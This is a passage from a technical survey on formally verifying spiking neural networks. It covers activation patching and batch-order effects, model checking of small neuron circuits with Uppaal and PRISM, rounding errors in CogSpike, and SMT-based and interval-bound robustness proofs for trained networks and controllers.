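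Another risk is that a replacement creates a state the network would never reach by itself, such as an attention part from one run combined with a local part from another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends combining patching with other tests, including control experiments that insert unrelated states. In Dikmen's study, all the inserted states came from the same recording. Inserting activity from a different recording of the same command would help show whether recovery depends on details of the original run or only on a typical pattern for that command.

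When a move had corrected a wrong label, restoring a part's original activity usually brought the error back, so a recovery is not always an improvement. Dikmen also points out that the method needs the unaltered recording, so it could not serve as a defence in normal use.

### One network, different answers

Dikmen's study also found a reproducibility problem in purely digital software. Programs usually process recordings in batches to save time. When Dikmen reversed the order of the recordings within each batch of 256, the labels of 531 out of 9,981 recordings changed. Average accuracy fell only from 86.33% to 85.86%, because many of the changes cancelled out.

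He traced the cause to how the program arranges data for two spiking stages in the attention part. In a simplified example, the program stores two recordings, x and y, with two time steps each, as the list x₁, x₂, y₁, y₂. It should give one neuron x₁ then x₂, and another y₁ then y₂. Instead, it treats the first half of the list as time step 1 and the second half as time step 2, so one neuron receives x₁ then y₁. The potential left by one person's recording then affects how the network processes another's.

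When Dikmen kept the recordings separate in both stages, changing their order left all the scores identical to the last bit. It is less clear which version is right, since the network had been trained with the mixing in place. Batches can also affect the result because programs extend shorter recordings with silence to match the longest in the batch, and this alone changed 344 labels.

The type of processor mattered much less. Dikmen repeated the 25,820 label-changing moves on an ordinary processor (CPU) and a graphics processor (GPU), one recording at a time. The results matched for all but 26 moves (99.8993%), and the same 13 recordings were vulnerable on both processors. He did not repeat the moves that had left the label unchanged, so the figure does not show whether some of those would change it on the CPU. The two processors gave different labels for two of the 9,981 unaltered recordings.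 Most differences between their scores were around two millionths, but a few were much larger. One would expect this if the processors round slightly differently and a potential occasionally lands on the other side of a threshold.

These differences have causes that a programmer can find and remove, unlike analog noise. When Dikmen reran the original batches in their original order, he reproduced all 9,981 labels. The differences still matter for verification because a proof about the network its designers describe, which processes one recording at a time, would not cover the program that processes 256 at once. Two of the 13 recordings that Dikmen found to be vulnerable were already misclassified when the program ran them in a batch.

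### Could these methods work on a mixed-signal chip?

An abductive explanation requires each neuron to count its input spikes exactly. BrainScaleS-2 could store weights of 0 and 1 without error, but it adds up the inputs as charge. Suppose a neuron has a threshold of 9.5, so that it should fire after ten spikes but not after nine. If its inputs are all 7% too weak, a typical deviation after the calibration by Weis and colleagues, ten spikes count as only 9.3 and the neuron stays silent. With the same error, a neuron with a threshold of 4.5 would still fire after five spikes, because they count as 4.65. Exact counting is therefore more realistic when thresholds are low.

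Counting over several time steps is harder because the chip's neurons leak, as *Surrogate gradients for analog neuromorphic computing* (2020) describes. Kuhn and colleagues note that in the chip's non-spiking mode, the capacitors return to a default voltage after each calculation. This removes leftover charge but also the memory that a spiking network needs.

A more practical option is to compute the explanation from a model and test it on the chip. The tester would hold the pixels in the explanation fixed, fill in the others at random, and see whether the label ever changes. *Scalable Network Emulation on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware* (Arnold, Spilger and colleagues, 2024) reports running each image of a digit for 30 microseconds, then waiting 50 microseconds for the analog circuits to settle. At that rate, a network small enough to fit on the chip could process a million images in 80 seconds,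 not counting data transfer. The result would be statistical evidence about the chip, not a proof.

Trying every timing change would also be fast. At the chip's accelerated speed, one second of speech takes about a millisecond, and 725,070 runs would take about 13 minutes. But because of noise, a tester would have to repeat each move many times and compare how often the label changed with and without it. If noise alone changed a correct label in 1% of runs, it would produce about 6,300 false alarms among the 628,171 moves that Dikmen applied to correctly classified recordings, more than the 5,157 harmful moves he found.

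Activation replacement requires the inspector to set the chip's internal state as well as record it, which is feasible for spikes. Arnold and colleagues ran networks too large for the chip by splitting them into parts, recording one layer's spikes on a computer and then playing them into the next. An inspector could use the same procedure to play back a mixture, with some neurons' spikes from the original run and the rest from the altered one. This works only where signals flow in one direction, because neurons connected in a loop have to run together and the chip generally cannot pause partway through a run.

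Another possibility is a setting that *Multi-timescale synaptic plasticity on analog neuromorphic hardware* (Atoui, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024) calls bypass mode, in which every spike that reaches a neuron makes it fire, so it repeats its input. Atoui and colleagues used such a neuron to copy a spike train while they studied a learning rule. An inspector could disconnect a neuron's usual inputs and use this mode to force a recorded spike train into a running network, even inside a loop.

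Membrane potentials are much harder to replace. Restoring a saved state would mean setting hundreds of voltages to the right values at the same instant. The chip's processors can change weights and neuron settings during a run, but these changes affect the voltages only indirectly. The saved values would also be imprecise because the chip's readout is limited.

Two runs on the same input produce different spikes, so even a test that restores only spikes has no single original state to restore. Before interpreting a recovered label, an inspector would need to insert spikes from one unaltered run into another on the same input and measure how often that changes the label.

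## What can model checkers prove about small spiking circuits?

A model checker explores every state that a model can reach, so it covers all the model's runs, however long they last, whereas trying every small change to one recording covers only a limited set of runs. Researchers have applied model checkers to spiking circuits of a few neurons, after simplifying the neuron model enough for the exploration to end.

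### A neuron as a timed automaton

De Maria, Di Giusto and Laversa (2018), in *Spiking Neural Networks modelled as Timed Automata with parameter learning*, turn each LIF neuron into a timed automaton. This is a machine with a few modes, called locations, and one or more clocks that all run at the same speed. The clock readings determine when the machine may or must change location, and a change can reset a clock. The neuron needs one clock and three locations:

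1. **Accumulation.** For a fixed period T, the automaton adds up the weights of all incoming spikes. Call the total a.
2. **Decision.** At the end of the period, the potential p becomes a + ⌊g·p⌋, where g is the decay factor and the brackets mean rounding down. If p is below the threshold, a new accumulation period begins. Otherwise the neuron fires. The decision takes no time.
3. **Waiting.** After a spike, the automaton ignores all input for a refractory period R. It then sets the potential to zero and starts again.

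Suppose T is 3 milliseconds, R is 5 milliseconds, g is 0.5 and the threshold is 7. If one spike of weight 4 arrives in every accumulation period, the potential is 4 after the first period, 4 + 2 = 6 after the second and 4 + 3 = 7 after the third. The neuron fires after 9 milliseconds, waits for 5, and repeats the cycle every 14 milliseconds.

The leak acts only once per period, so only the clock changes between jumps. This avoids the undecidability of general hybrid automata, but the model loses some timing information because two spikes in the same accumulation period have the same effect regardless of their order or spacing.

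A network is a set of these automata running in parallel. When one fires, every accumulating neuron it feeds adds the corresponding weight at the same instant. Another automaton supplies the input and can emit spikes at any time, as long as they are a minimum interval apart, so the model checker Uppaal examines every such input sequence instead of a chosen few.

### Behaviours proved and ruled out

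De Maria and colleagues first prove by hand that the neuron's output spikes are always at least T + R apart, which is 8 milliseconds in the example. They also state this as a formula for the model checker: in every run, whenever an output spike occurs, the clock measuring the time since the previous one reads at least T + R.

A neuron also never fires if its threshold is at least

a_max / (1 − g)

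where a_max is the largest total input in one period. In the example this limit is 4 / 0.5 = 8. With a threshold of 8 instead of 7, the potential would reach 7 and stay there, since 4 + ⌊3.5⌋ is again 7. An inspector could use this formula to find neurons that cannot contribute to a network's output.

They then turn to a list of typical firing patterns that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich compiled for comparing neuron models. Their neuron shows three of them:

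- Tonic spiking means that a constant input produces regular output spikes. One pair of formulas expresses that every output spike eventually leads to another. To prove that the spikes are regular as well, the user finds the interval by simulation and asks the model checker whether every later interval is the same.
- An integrator fires whenever enough of its inputs spike within the same accumulation period.
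- Excitability means that stronger input makes the neuron fire more often.

The paper also proves that this neuron cannot produce several other patterns. It cannot fire in bursts, because a burst requires spikes closer together than T + R. Under constant input, it can neither fire once and then stay silent nor gradually slow down, because each reset erases its state, so it must respond to the same input the same way every time. For each missing pattern, De Maria and colleagues describe an addition to the automaton that makes the pattern possible.

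They also used the model checker to find weights. The user writes a formula for the desired output, and if the network violates it, Uppaal returns a run that shows the violation. An algorithm then works backward from the output neuron, strengthening or weakening synapses depending on whether a spike was missing or unwanted. In a diamond-shaped network, where one neuron feeds two others that both feed a fourth, all the weights started at 0.1 and the fourth neuron never fired. Three rounds raised the weights to 0.3, and the fourth neuron then fired every 20 time units as required. The largest network in the paper has four neurons that inhibit one another. The algorithm found weights with which a chosen neuron silences the others by time 70 in every possible run.

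### Archetypes

Circuits of mutually inhibiting neurons are one example of what this research group calls neuronal archetypes, small circuits that each perform a basic function and may be building blocks for larger ones. *On the use of formal methods to model and verify neuronal archetypes* (De Maria, Bahrami and colleagues, 2022) lists six archetypes, each with at least one property that a model checker proved.

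| Archetype | Connections | Proved behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Simple series | each neuron excites the next | delays the input, and may filter out some spikes |
| Series with multiple outputs | the same, but every neuron's output counts | neurons are active one at a time |
| Parallel composition | one neuron excites several | the branches act as filters side by side |
| Negative loop | A excites B, B inhibits A | oscillation |
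| Inhibition of a behaviour | A inhibits B | B ends up silenced |
| Contralateral inhibition | neurons inhibit one another | one keeps firing, the rest fall silent |

The group's earlier paper, *Verification of Temporal Properties of Neuronal Archetypes Modeled as Synchronous Reactive Systems* (de Maria, Muzy and colleagues, 2016), makes the LIF neuron finite in a different way. In principle, an input's effect on a leaky neuron shrinks but never reaches zero, so the model ignores any input whose remaining effect is below a chosen limit. If the potential halves at every step and the limit is 1%, the model needs to store only the last seven steps, because 0.5^7 is about 0.8%. The model also multiplies the parameters by ten to work with whole numbers.

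One of their neurons has a threshold of 105. An input spike contributes 100 when it arrives, then 50, 30, 20 and 10 over the next four steps, and nothing after that. The neuron therefore filters out isolated spikes, but a second spike up to four steps after the first raises the total to at least 110. The proofs cover most properties for all possible inputs, but only for particular values of the weights, thresholds and leak.

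A proof assistant can remove this restriction. In *Modelling and Verifying Neuronal Archetypes in Rocq*, Bahrami, Zucchini and colleagues (2025) write proofs that the Rocq program checks line by line. Their proofs can cover any input sequence, any parameter values that meet stated conditions, and chains of any length. They add a seventh archetype, two neurons that excite each other, and prove a representative property for six of the seven.

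A neuron with a single input copies that input with a delay if the weight is at least as large as the threshold. Each input spike makes the neuron fire, and the reset then clears the potential. If no spike arrives, the potential stays at zero. This argument applies to every weight and threshold that satisfy the condition, whereas a model checker would need particular values or ranges. But a person has to find the argument, while a model checker runs mostly automatically once it has the model and the formula.

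### Richer neurons and controllers

The LIF neuron reproduces only three of Izhikevich's 20 firing patterns, but his own, more complex model reproduces all of them. In *Model based verification of spiking neural networks in cyber physical systems*, Pradhan, King and colleagues (2023) translated this model into networks of timed automata and verified all 20 patterns, which they say had not been done before.

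They then built two spiking controllers. One is a PID controller, a standard type that reacts to the current error, its accumulation over time and its rate of change. The other keeps a car at a suitable distance from the one in front. Pradhan and colleagues say they attempted both ordinary and statistical model checking on these controllers. Statistical model checking, which *A Formal Probabilistic Model of the Inhibitory Control Circuit* describes as testing a property through several simulations, gives weaker evidence. If 300 randomly chosen runs are all safe, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of runs are unsafe, but the test could easily have missed a crash that happens in one run out of a thousand. A later paper, *Configuring Safe Spiking Neural Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems through Formal Verification* (2024), reports results for five benchmark controllers.

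### Neurons that fire by chance

So far, a neuron with a given potential either fires or does not. To represent temporal noise, a model can instead give the neuron a probability of firing. The usual mathematical form is a discrete-time Markov chain, which consists of

- a finite set of states,
- a starting state, and
- for each state, the probabilities of moving to every state at the next step, which add up to 1.

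These probabilities depend only on the current state, so the state must include any relevant history, such as the time since the last spike.

Suppose a neuron is just below its threshold and has a 50% chance of firing at each step. The probability that it fires within three steps is 1 − 0.5^3 = 87.5%. The probability that it eventually fires is 1, although a run in which it never fires is still possible. A probabilistic model checker computes such probabilities for much more complicated chains without simulating individual runs.

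Yao, De Maria and De Simone (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Spiking Neural Networks with Contract-Based Verification*, use PRISM, a widely used model checker. In their model, a neuron's firing probability rises in steps from 0, when its potential is far below the threshold, to 1, when it is far above. After a spike, the neuron cannot fire for a few time steps, then fires with reduced probability for a few more.

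They tested a pair of neurons that inhibit each other while receiving constant input. One of the formulas was

P=? [ F G ( y₂ = 0 ∧ F ( y₁ = 1 ) ) ]

Here y is 1 when a neuron fires and 0 when it does not, F means "eventually", G means "always from then on", and ∧ means "and". The formula stands for the probability that, from some moment on, neuron 2 never fires again while neuron 1 always eventually fires again. PRISM took about a third of a second to compute that this probability is 1. It also verified that neuron 2 is certain to stay silent after the first 100 steps.

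The answer is exactly 1 because the model assumes that a neuron has zero probability of firing when its potential is far enough below the threshold. If neuron 2 instead kept a one-in-a-million chance of firing at every step, it would almost surely fire again eventually, and the answer would be 0. This matters for mixed-signal chips because the thermal noise in an analog circuit has no sharp upper limit. A question with a time limit is less sensitive to this assumption. The probability that neuron 2 stays silent for the next 1,000 steps would fall only from 1 to about 0.999.

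### Contracts between neurons

Yao and colleagues would like to derive the behaviour of a large circuit from promises about its parts, known as assume/guarantee contracts. A contract for a neuron has the form "if the input meets this condition, the output will meet that one." For example, the contract might be that if input spikes arrive at least 20 steps apart, the neuron answers each of them within 5 steps with a probability of at least 95%. If three such neurons form a chain, and each one's output also meets the next one's input condition, the chain answers within 15 steps with a probability of at least

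0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 85.7%

A model checker would then need to examine each neuron only by itself, never the whole chain.

The input conditions are essential. De Maria and colleagues note in the 2022 paper on archetypes that properties of individual components generally do not hold when the components are combined. In the example, the first neuron may respond late to one spike and promptly to the next, so its two output spikes could be as little as 15 or 16 steps apart, which breaks the second neuron's input condition. The designer would have to require wider spacing at the start of the chain or prove that the second neuron tolerates closer spikes.

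Yao and colleagues do not yet have such a method, despite their paper's title. Their tools do not support contracts directly, so they wrote formulas for each complete circuit by hand, and they describe the step from individual neurons to requirements on the whole circuit as largely future work. Their largest circuit has three neurons. In one version, the third neuron fires if the first fires alone, and in another it fires only if the first two both fire.

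### How fast the number of states grows

CogSpike, a program from the same university, shows why a way to check neurons separately would be so valuable. *A Formal Tool for Verification of Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks* (Zandian Jazi, De Maria and Leturc, 2026) presents it as a single tool for drawing a circuit, simulating it and checking it with PRISM. The simulator and the PRISM model follow the same equations, so users do not have to translate the circuit by hand.

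Zandian Jazi and colleagues counted the reachable states of seven small circuits. A fork has one neuron feeding two others, and a convergent circuit has two neurons feeding one. The most detailed setting includes both refractory stages. The last column gives the results after rounding every weight to one of seven levels.

| Circuit | Neurons | Exact weights, no refractory period | Exact weights, with refractory periods | Rounded weights |
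|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single neuron | 1 | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| Chain | 2 | 23 | 246 | 11 |
| Chain | 3 | 275 | 13,180 | 28 |
| Chain | 4 | 6,917 | 362,289 | 88 |
| Fork | 3 | 83 | 3,388 | 15 |
| Convergent | 3 | 20 | 65 | 16 |
| Diamond | 5 | 1,511 | out of memory | 98 |

In the most detailed setting, adding a fourth neuron to the chain multiplies the number of states by 27. If a fifth did the same, the chain would have about 10 million states. Neurons further down the chain receive more varied input, so they reach more of their possible states. The five-neuron diamond exhausted the 2 gigabytes available to PRISM's symbolic engine, which stores sets of states in compressed form. More memory would help, but at this rate a checker that stores each state separately would need about 27 times as much for each additional neuron.

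Rounding probably accounts for only part of the four-neuron chain's reduction from 362,289 states to 88 in the last column. The paper's formula for the size of a rounded neuron contains no refractory periods, so the fairer comparison is with the 6,917 states of the exact model without them, which gives a 79-fold reduction. Zandian Jazi and colleagues calculate a much larger reduction, about 17-fold per neuron and almost 90,000-fold for the chain, but they count every possible combination of variable values, including those that the circuit never reaches.

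When the model includes refractory periods, PRISM can handle chains of an estimated four neurons exactly, or eight with rounding. For diamonds, the estimates are fewer than four neurons exactly and five or six with rounding. Even a single core of a DYNAP-SE chip has far more neurons than that.

### What rounding changes

CogSpike's original weights lie between −100 and 100. To round to seven levels, it multiplies each weight by 3/100 and takes the nearest whole number, from −3 to 3. It scales the threshold in the same way but always rounds it up, so that the neuron fires less easily. At each step, it also rounds down the potential that remains after the leak.

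The paper gives an example in which this goes wrong. A neuron has a threshold of 120 and two inputs of weight 50. If both inputs spike once at the same moment, they contribute 100 and the neuron stays silent. After scaling, each weight is 1.5, which rounds to 2, and the threshold is 3.6, which rounds to 4. The two spikes now reach the threshold, and the neuron fires. Rounding can also silence a neuron that should fire. A single spike of weight 80 meets a threshold of 80, but after scaling and rounding, the weight is 2 and the threshold is 3.

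Zandian Jazi and colleagues prove how large such errors can be. Let S be the sum of the weights of the inputs that spike, θ the threshold and m the number of inputs. With seven levels, the rounded neuron is certain to

- fire if S is at least θ + 100 · (m/2 + 1)/3
- stay silent if S is less than θ − 100 · m/6

Between these two limits, the exact and rounded neurons may disagree. For the neuron with a threshold of 120 and two inputs, the limits are about 87 and 187, and the sum of 100 lies between them. With ten inputs, the limits are −47 and 320. If all ten inputs are excitatory, S cannot be negative, so the theorem never guarantees silence.

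Using more levels narrows the zone. For example, if the two-input neuron exceeds its threshold by 20, 21 levels are enough to preserve the spike. Eliminating the zone for two inputs would take more than 400 levels, which would undo the savings.

The theorem also covers only a single step and excludes any potential left from earlier steps. Over several steps, small rounding errors can change the neuron's behaviour completely. For example, a neuron with a decay factor of 0.9 and a threshold of 100 may receive a spike of weight 33 at every step. Its exact potential is 33, then 62.7, then 89.4, then 113.5, so it fires on the fourth step and keeps firing regularly. The rounded neuron has a weight of 1 and a threshold of 3. Its potential is 1 after the first step, but the leak reduces this to 0.9, which rounds down to 0. The next spike only brings it back to 1, so it never reaches the threshold.

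This contradicts the paper's claim that rounding preserves tonic spiking if the input exceeds the threshold times 1 − g. In the example, the input is 1 and the threshold times 1 − g is only 0.3. The contradiction applies to CogSpike's deterministic setting, since in the probabilistic ones a potential of 1 may still have some chance of causing a spike. The automaton of De Maria and colleagues also rounds down, but it uses larger numbers, so rounding matters less. With a weight of 33, the potentials would be 33, 62, 88 and 112, and the neuron would still fire on the fourth step.

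A second theorem in the CogSpike paper states that a rounded neuron below its threshold never fires again if its total input is zero at every later step. Zandian Jazi and colleagues consider this the most important guarantee in practice because it supports conclusions such as "the losing neuron stays silent forever." If the inputs really stop, the conclusion also holds for the exact neuron, whose potential can then only decay. But the losing neuron in a contest still receives input, and its total may round to zero without being exactly zero.

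Suppose a neuron with a threshold of 100 and a decay factor of 0.95 receives an excitatory spike of weight 60 and an inhibitory spike of weight −50 at every step. After rounding, the weights are 2 and −2, so they cancel and the theorem guarantees that the neuron never fires. Without rounding, the neuron receives a net input of 10 at every step and fires on the fourteenth.

A property proved for all runs of a simplified model also holds for the original circuit if the simplification keeps every behaviour of the original, even if it adds others. The property also carries over if the simplification merges only states that behave identically. CogSpike's rounding meets neither condition, because it can remove a spike that the original circuit would produce. A property proved for the rounded circuit is therefore only a hypothesis about the exact one, except for silence after the inputs stop and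 single-step decisions outside the grey zone. Users can simulate the circuit with its exact weights to look for counterexamples, or use PRISM on the exact model if the circuit is small enough.

Designers could avoid the problem by building the circuit with the seven rounded weights, if it still performs its task well enough. A proof would then apply directly to a program or digital chip that follows the same rules, including the rounding of the potential, but not to a mixed-signal chip, whose membrane voltages do not change in whole units.

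## What can be guaranteed for trained spiking networks?

Model checkers can explore circuits of a few neurons, but a network trained to recognize images has dozens to thousands. For such networks, researchers usually try to prove only local robustness, which means that no change to an input within a small limit alters the network's classification over a fixed number of time steps. A program can decide this exactly for small networks, but the guarantees available for larger ones are weaker or cover smaller changes.

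### A neuron as a list of constraints

In *SMT-Based Modeling and Verification of Spiking Neural Networks*, Banerjee, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) translated spiking networks into constraints for the SMT solver Z3 and tested the method on MNIST and on Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements. Their constraints use linear real arithmetic, in which formulas can add variables, multiply them by fixed numbers and compare the results. This is enough for a trained network because its weights are fixed.

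A single neuron over two time steps shows what such constraints look like. The neuron has a decay factor of 0.5 and a threshold of 1, and its reset subtracts the threshold. Input a has weight 0.6 and spikes at both steps. Input b has weight 0.3 and is silent. We want to prove that the neuron stays silent even if an adversary adds or deletes one input spike. Let a₁ be 1 if input a spikes at step 1 and 0 otherwise, and similarly for the other inputs and for the output y. The solver receives these constraints:

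- a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂, y₁ and y₂ are each 0 or 1
- p₁ = 0.6a₁ + 0.3b₁
- either p₁ ≥ 1 and y₁ = 1, or p₁ < 1 and y₁ = 0
- p₂ = 0.5(p₁ − y₁) + 0.6a₂ + 0.3b₂
- either p₂ ≥ 1 and y₂ = 1, or p₂ < 1 and y₂ = 0
- (1 − a₁) + b₁ + (1 − a₂) + b₂ ≤ 1
- y₁ = 1 or y₂ = 1

The sixth line counts the changes to the input and limits them to one. The last line is the negation of the property we want to prove, so any solution is a counterexample.

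Without changes, the potential is 0.6 and then 0.9, so the neuron stays silent. The solver can find a solution with b₁ = 1, where the extra spike raises the first potential to 0.9. Half of that remains at the next step, so the second potential is 0.45 + 0.6 = 1.05, and the neuron fires one step after the extra spike. If b had a weight of 0.05, no single change could raise the potential above 0.95. The constraints would then have no solution, which would prove that the neuron stays silent.

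Verifying a whole network requires a variable for the membrane potential and a spike-or-no-spike constraint for every neuron at every time step. Five hundred neurons over ten steps give 5,000 such constraints and up to 2^5000 combinations of spikes, although a solver can often rule out many combinations at once.

### Running the network on every shift

Seong and colleagues wrote similar constraints for latency coding. Their neurons have no leak, so a neuron's potential is the summed weights of all inputs that have already spiked. Only each neuron's first spike matters, and a neuron that never reaches its threshold counts as firing at the last step. A tie for the first output spike counts as a failure.

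They tested 14 images on each network, with five time steps and a budget of one. The table shows the results for MNIST.

| Hidden neurons | Coding and method | Robust | Mean time | Not robust | Mean time | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | rate, solver | 0 | – | 14 | 3,657 s | 0 |
| 10 | latency, solver | 11 | 2,660 s | 3 | 1,616 s | 0 |
| 10 | latency, enumeration | 11 | 0.161 s | 3 | 0.089 s | 0 |
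| 20 | rate, solver | 0 | – | 12 | 46,000 s | 2 |
| 20 | latency, solver | 12 | 17,000 s | 2 | 10,000 s | 0 |
| 20 | latency, enumeration | 12 | 0.168 s | 2 | 0.001 s | 0 |

Enumeration, which Seong and colleagues call direct counterexample search, generates every allowed shift, runs the network on each one, and stops if the label changes. For a network with ten hidden neurons, enumeration proved robustness about 16,500 times faster than the solver and reached the same verdicts.

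Enumeration is fast because a budget of one allows very few shifts. Each of N input spikes can move one step earlier or later, which gives 2N possibilities. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so enumeration needs at most 1,568 runs of a tiny network. The solver instead treats every potential and spike time inside the network as an unknown. Its running time grew exponentially with the number of time steps, even though extra steps add almost no new shifts at this budget.

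With a budget of two, the number of possible shifts grows to about 2N². There are 2N² − 2N ways to move two different spikes by one step each, and 2N ways to move one spike by two steps. For 784 pixels, that is about 1.2 million shifts. On a network with 512 hidden neurons and 256 time steps, the mean proof time rose from 5.1 seconds at budget one to 1,752 seconds at budget two. A budget of three would allow up to 640 million shifts and take days for a single image.

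Network size matters much less, because the time per run is roughly proportional to the number of hidden neurons and steps. Dikmen's complete enumeration of single timing changes on a far larger speech network was possible for the same reason. Solvers might still be better at large budgets, where they could rule out many shifts together, but these experiments do not show this. Enumeration also requires spikes to move by whole time steps, because there would be infinitely many shifts to try if a spike could move by any fraction of a millisecond.

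The published pseudocode returns only shifts that use up the whole budget, so with a budget of two it would skip every shift of a single spike by one step. The program that Seong and colleagues ran may not have this fault, but anyone who copies the pseudocode can cover the missing shifts by also running it at every smaller budget, which adds little time.

The networks were also poor classifiers. With latency coding, accuracy was 59% for ten hidden neurons and 79% for twenty. With rate coding, it was 52% and 61%. Ordinary small networks do far better on MNIST. Seong and colleagues defined robustness relative to the network's own label, correct or not, so some of the proofs may guarantee that a wrong answer is stable.

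### Networks that send only changes

A sigma-delta network is a variant of a spiking network for data that changes slowly, such as video. A neuron sends a message only when its value has changed enough, containing the size of the change rounded to a fixed step. The receiving neuron adds up the changes to recover the value. Suppose the step is 0.1 and a neuron's value is 0.50, 0.52, 0.90 and 0.91 in four successive frames. It sends 0.5, nothing, 0.4 and nothing, and the receiver's total is 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9.

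In a leaky neuron, the effect of a lost spike fades, but if the message of 0.4 were lost here, the receiver's total would stay 0.4 too low until something reset it. A verifier therefore cannot treat the frames separately.

In *Modeling and Verification of Sigma Delta Neural Networks*, Das (2025) encoded sigma-delta neurons as SMT constraints and presented this as the first formal verification framework for them. The robustness property, which comes from video processing, requires the label to stay the same despite dropped frames and changes to some pixels in some frames. Das tested it on sequences of MNIST digits, including some of four and eight frames, and compared a plain encoding with one that first calculates intervals for the quantities in the network. These intervals can save time because the solver can ignore values outside them.

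Das also adapted the method to a sigma-delta version of PilotNet, a network that predicts a car's steering angle from camera images. PilotNet is probably too large to verify by encoding it directly, so Das proposes to remove neurons and account for every effect they could have had. A proof for the smaller network then also holds for the original, which is not the case with CogSpike's rounding. If the proof fails, the verifier restores some neurons and tries again.

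### Keeping a controller within its range

Trained networks are used for control as well as classification, and a controller must keep its output within a safe range. *Configuring Safe Spiking Neural Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems through Formal Verification* addresses controllers that engineers train as conventional networks and then convert to spiking ones.

The converted neurons can emit spikes of different sizes. A neuron with a threshold of 1 that receives 4.6 at every step emits a spike of size 4 and keeps the remaining 0.6. At the next step it has 5.2, emits 5 and keeps 0.2. Over five steps it emits 4, 5, 4, 5 and 5, which average exactly 4.6. If the neuron has no leak, its average output after T steps differs from the correct value by less than 1/T. More steps make the controller more accurate but slower, so the designer has to choose a number of steps that fits the time available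 for each decision.

The method raises the number of steps one at a time. At each step count, it first compares the spiking controller with the original on sample inputs. If the average squared error is small enough, it tries 500 random inputs and looks for an output outside the range. It attempts a proof only if it finds none, using a mixed-integer linear programming solver. Such solvers handle linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, which suits neurons that emit whole-number spikes. The table shows the results for five standard controllers, two of them for cruise control.

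| Controller | Hidden layers | Steps checked | Result | Permitted range | Estimated range at most steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 1 | 10 | proved | −15.51 to 15.34 | – |
| Double pendulum | 2 | 6 | proved | two outputs | – |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 4 to 20 | violated | −0.781 to −0.543 | −0.781 to −0.510 |
| Cruise control | 3 | 3 to 5 | violated | −1.460 to −0.732 | −1.466 to −0.664 |
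| Cruise control | 5 | 3 to 5 | violated | −8.820 to −6.850 | −8.901 to −6.787 |

The two proofs took 0.07 and 3.7 seconds. For the other three, random inputs were enough to find violations, so the solver wasn't needed to reject them. Estimating how far their outputs could stray took much longer, up to 6.6 hours for the deeper cruise controller.

A small average error does not guarantee that the output stays in range. With three steps, the double pendulum's controller met a looser accuracy target but still left the range; it needed four to stay inside. For the deeper cruise controller, the estimated range was slightly wider at five steps than at three, although the average error had fallen by two thirds. Solver timeouts may explain part of this, because the method assumes the worse value when the solver times out.

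The permitted range is the range of outputs computed for the original controller under the same starting conditions, so a spiking controller could violate it without dropping a pendulum or hitting a car. Proving that the controller stays within the range does not establish safety either, because the model contains no pendulum and the range comes from a single control decision. A long series of permitted outputs could still let the pendulum fall.

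### Bounds through a threshold

Exact methods become impractical when a network is large and the input can change in many places. An alternative is to calculate, layer by layer, an interval that contains every possible value of each potential. If the final intervals separate the correct label from the others, the label is guaranteed. The method is incomplete because when the intervals overlap, it can't determine whether the label could change.

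Liang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Robust Spiking Neural Network Against Adversarial Perturbation*, developed two such methods for spiking networks. The simpler one, S-IBP, uses only intervals. It has three rules for a neuron with threshold θ whose potential lies between l and u before the reset:

1. If u is below θ, the neuron is certainly silent and keeps its potential.
2. If l is at least θ, the neuron certainly fires, and its potential returns to zero.
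3. Otherwise it may or may not fire, and the potential after the reset lies between min(0, l) and θ.

Take a neuron with a threshold of 1, a decay factor of 0.5 and three inputs with weights 0.8, 0.4 and −0.3. At step 1, the first input spikes and the other two may or may not. The potential is therefore at least 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and at most 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2. The third rule applies, so the output is uncertain and the potential after the reset lies between 0 and 1. At step 2, only the first input spikes. Half of the old potential remains, so the new one lies between 0.8 and 1.3, and the output is uncertain again. The interval method therefore bounds the number of output spikes between zero and two.

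The neuron actually fires exactly once in all four cases:

| Uncertain inputs that spike | Potential at step 1 | Output | Potential at step 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.80 | none | 1.20 | spike |
| weight 0.4 | 1.20 | spike | 0.80 | none |
| weight −0.3 | 0.50 | none | 1.05 | spike |
| both | 0.90 | none | 1.25 | spike |

The bound is loose because the interval method does not account for the link between the spike and the leftover potential. If the neuron fires at step 1, no potential is left, and if it does not fire, at least 0.5 is left. A label that depends on the number of spikes would be certain here, but the method could not prove it.

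The second method, S-CROWN, keeps part of this link by using linear formulas instead of fixed limits. If s is 1 when the neuron fires and 0 when it does not, the potential after the reset lies between (1 − s)·l and (1 − s)·θ in the uncertain case. With s₁ for the output at step 1, the potential at step 2 is therefore at least

0.8 + 0.5 · 0.5 · (1 − s₁) = 1.05 − 0.25s₁

S-CROWN also replaces the threshold with a straight line that never lies above the true output. For a potential p between 0.8 and 1.3, that line is (p − 1)/0.3. Together, these formulas give

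s₁ + s₂ ≥ s₁ + (0.05 − 0.25s₁)/0.3 = (1 + s₁)/6

The number of spikes is at least 1/6, and since it must be a whole number, it is at least 1. S-CROWN therefore proves that the neuron fires at least once, which the intervals alone could not show, but S-CROWN still cannot rule out a second spike.

Such losses accumulate with every layer and time step. Liang and colleagues used the bounds to train networks so that the correct label would score highest even under the worst values. The networks normally run for ten steps, but calculating the bounds over three steps worked best during training. Fewer steps did not capture the network's behaviour over time, and more may have made the bounds too loose.

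Neurons whose potential stays close to the threshold cause most of the difficulty in verification. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* that these neurons are also the main limit on robustness in directly trained spiking networks, because a small disturbance can switch their output. Part of their remedy is to make firing probabilistic, which improved resistance to attacks. This would not help an interval method, because a neuron that fires at random near its threshold has an uncertain output even when its input is known exactly.

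### Better resistance without a certificate

Liang and colleagues trained much larger networks than Seong and colleagues verified. One was fully connected, with layers of 512, 256 and 10 neurons (about 535,000 weights for MNIST), and another had two convolutional layers. They attacked 300 images from each dataset. In the best case, compared with ordinary training, training a convolutional network with the bounds reduced the share of images on which the attack caused errors from 50.7% to 13.0%, but raised the error on unaltered images from 0.3% to 4.0%.

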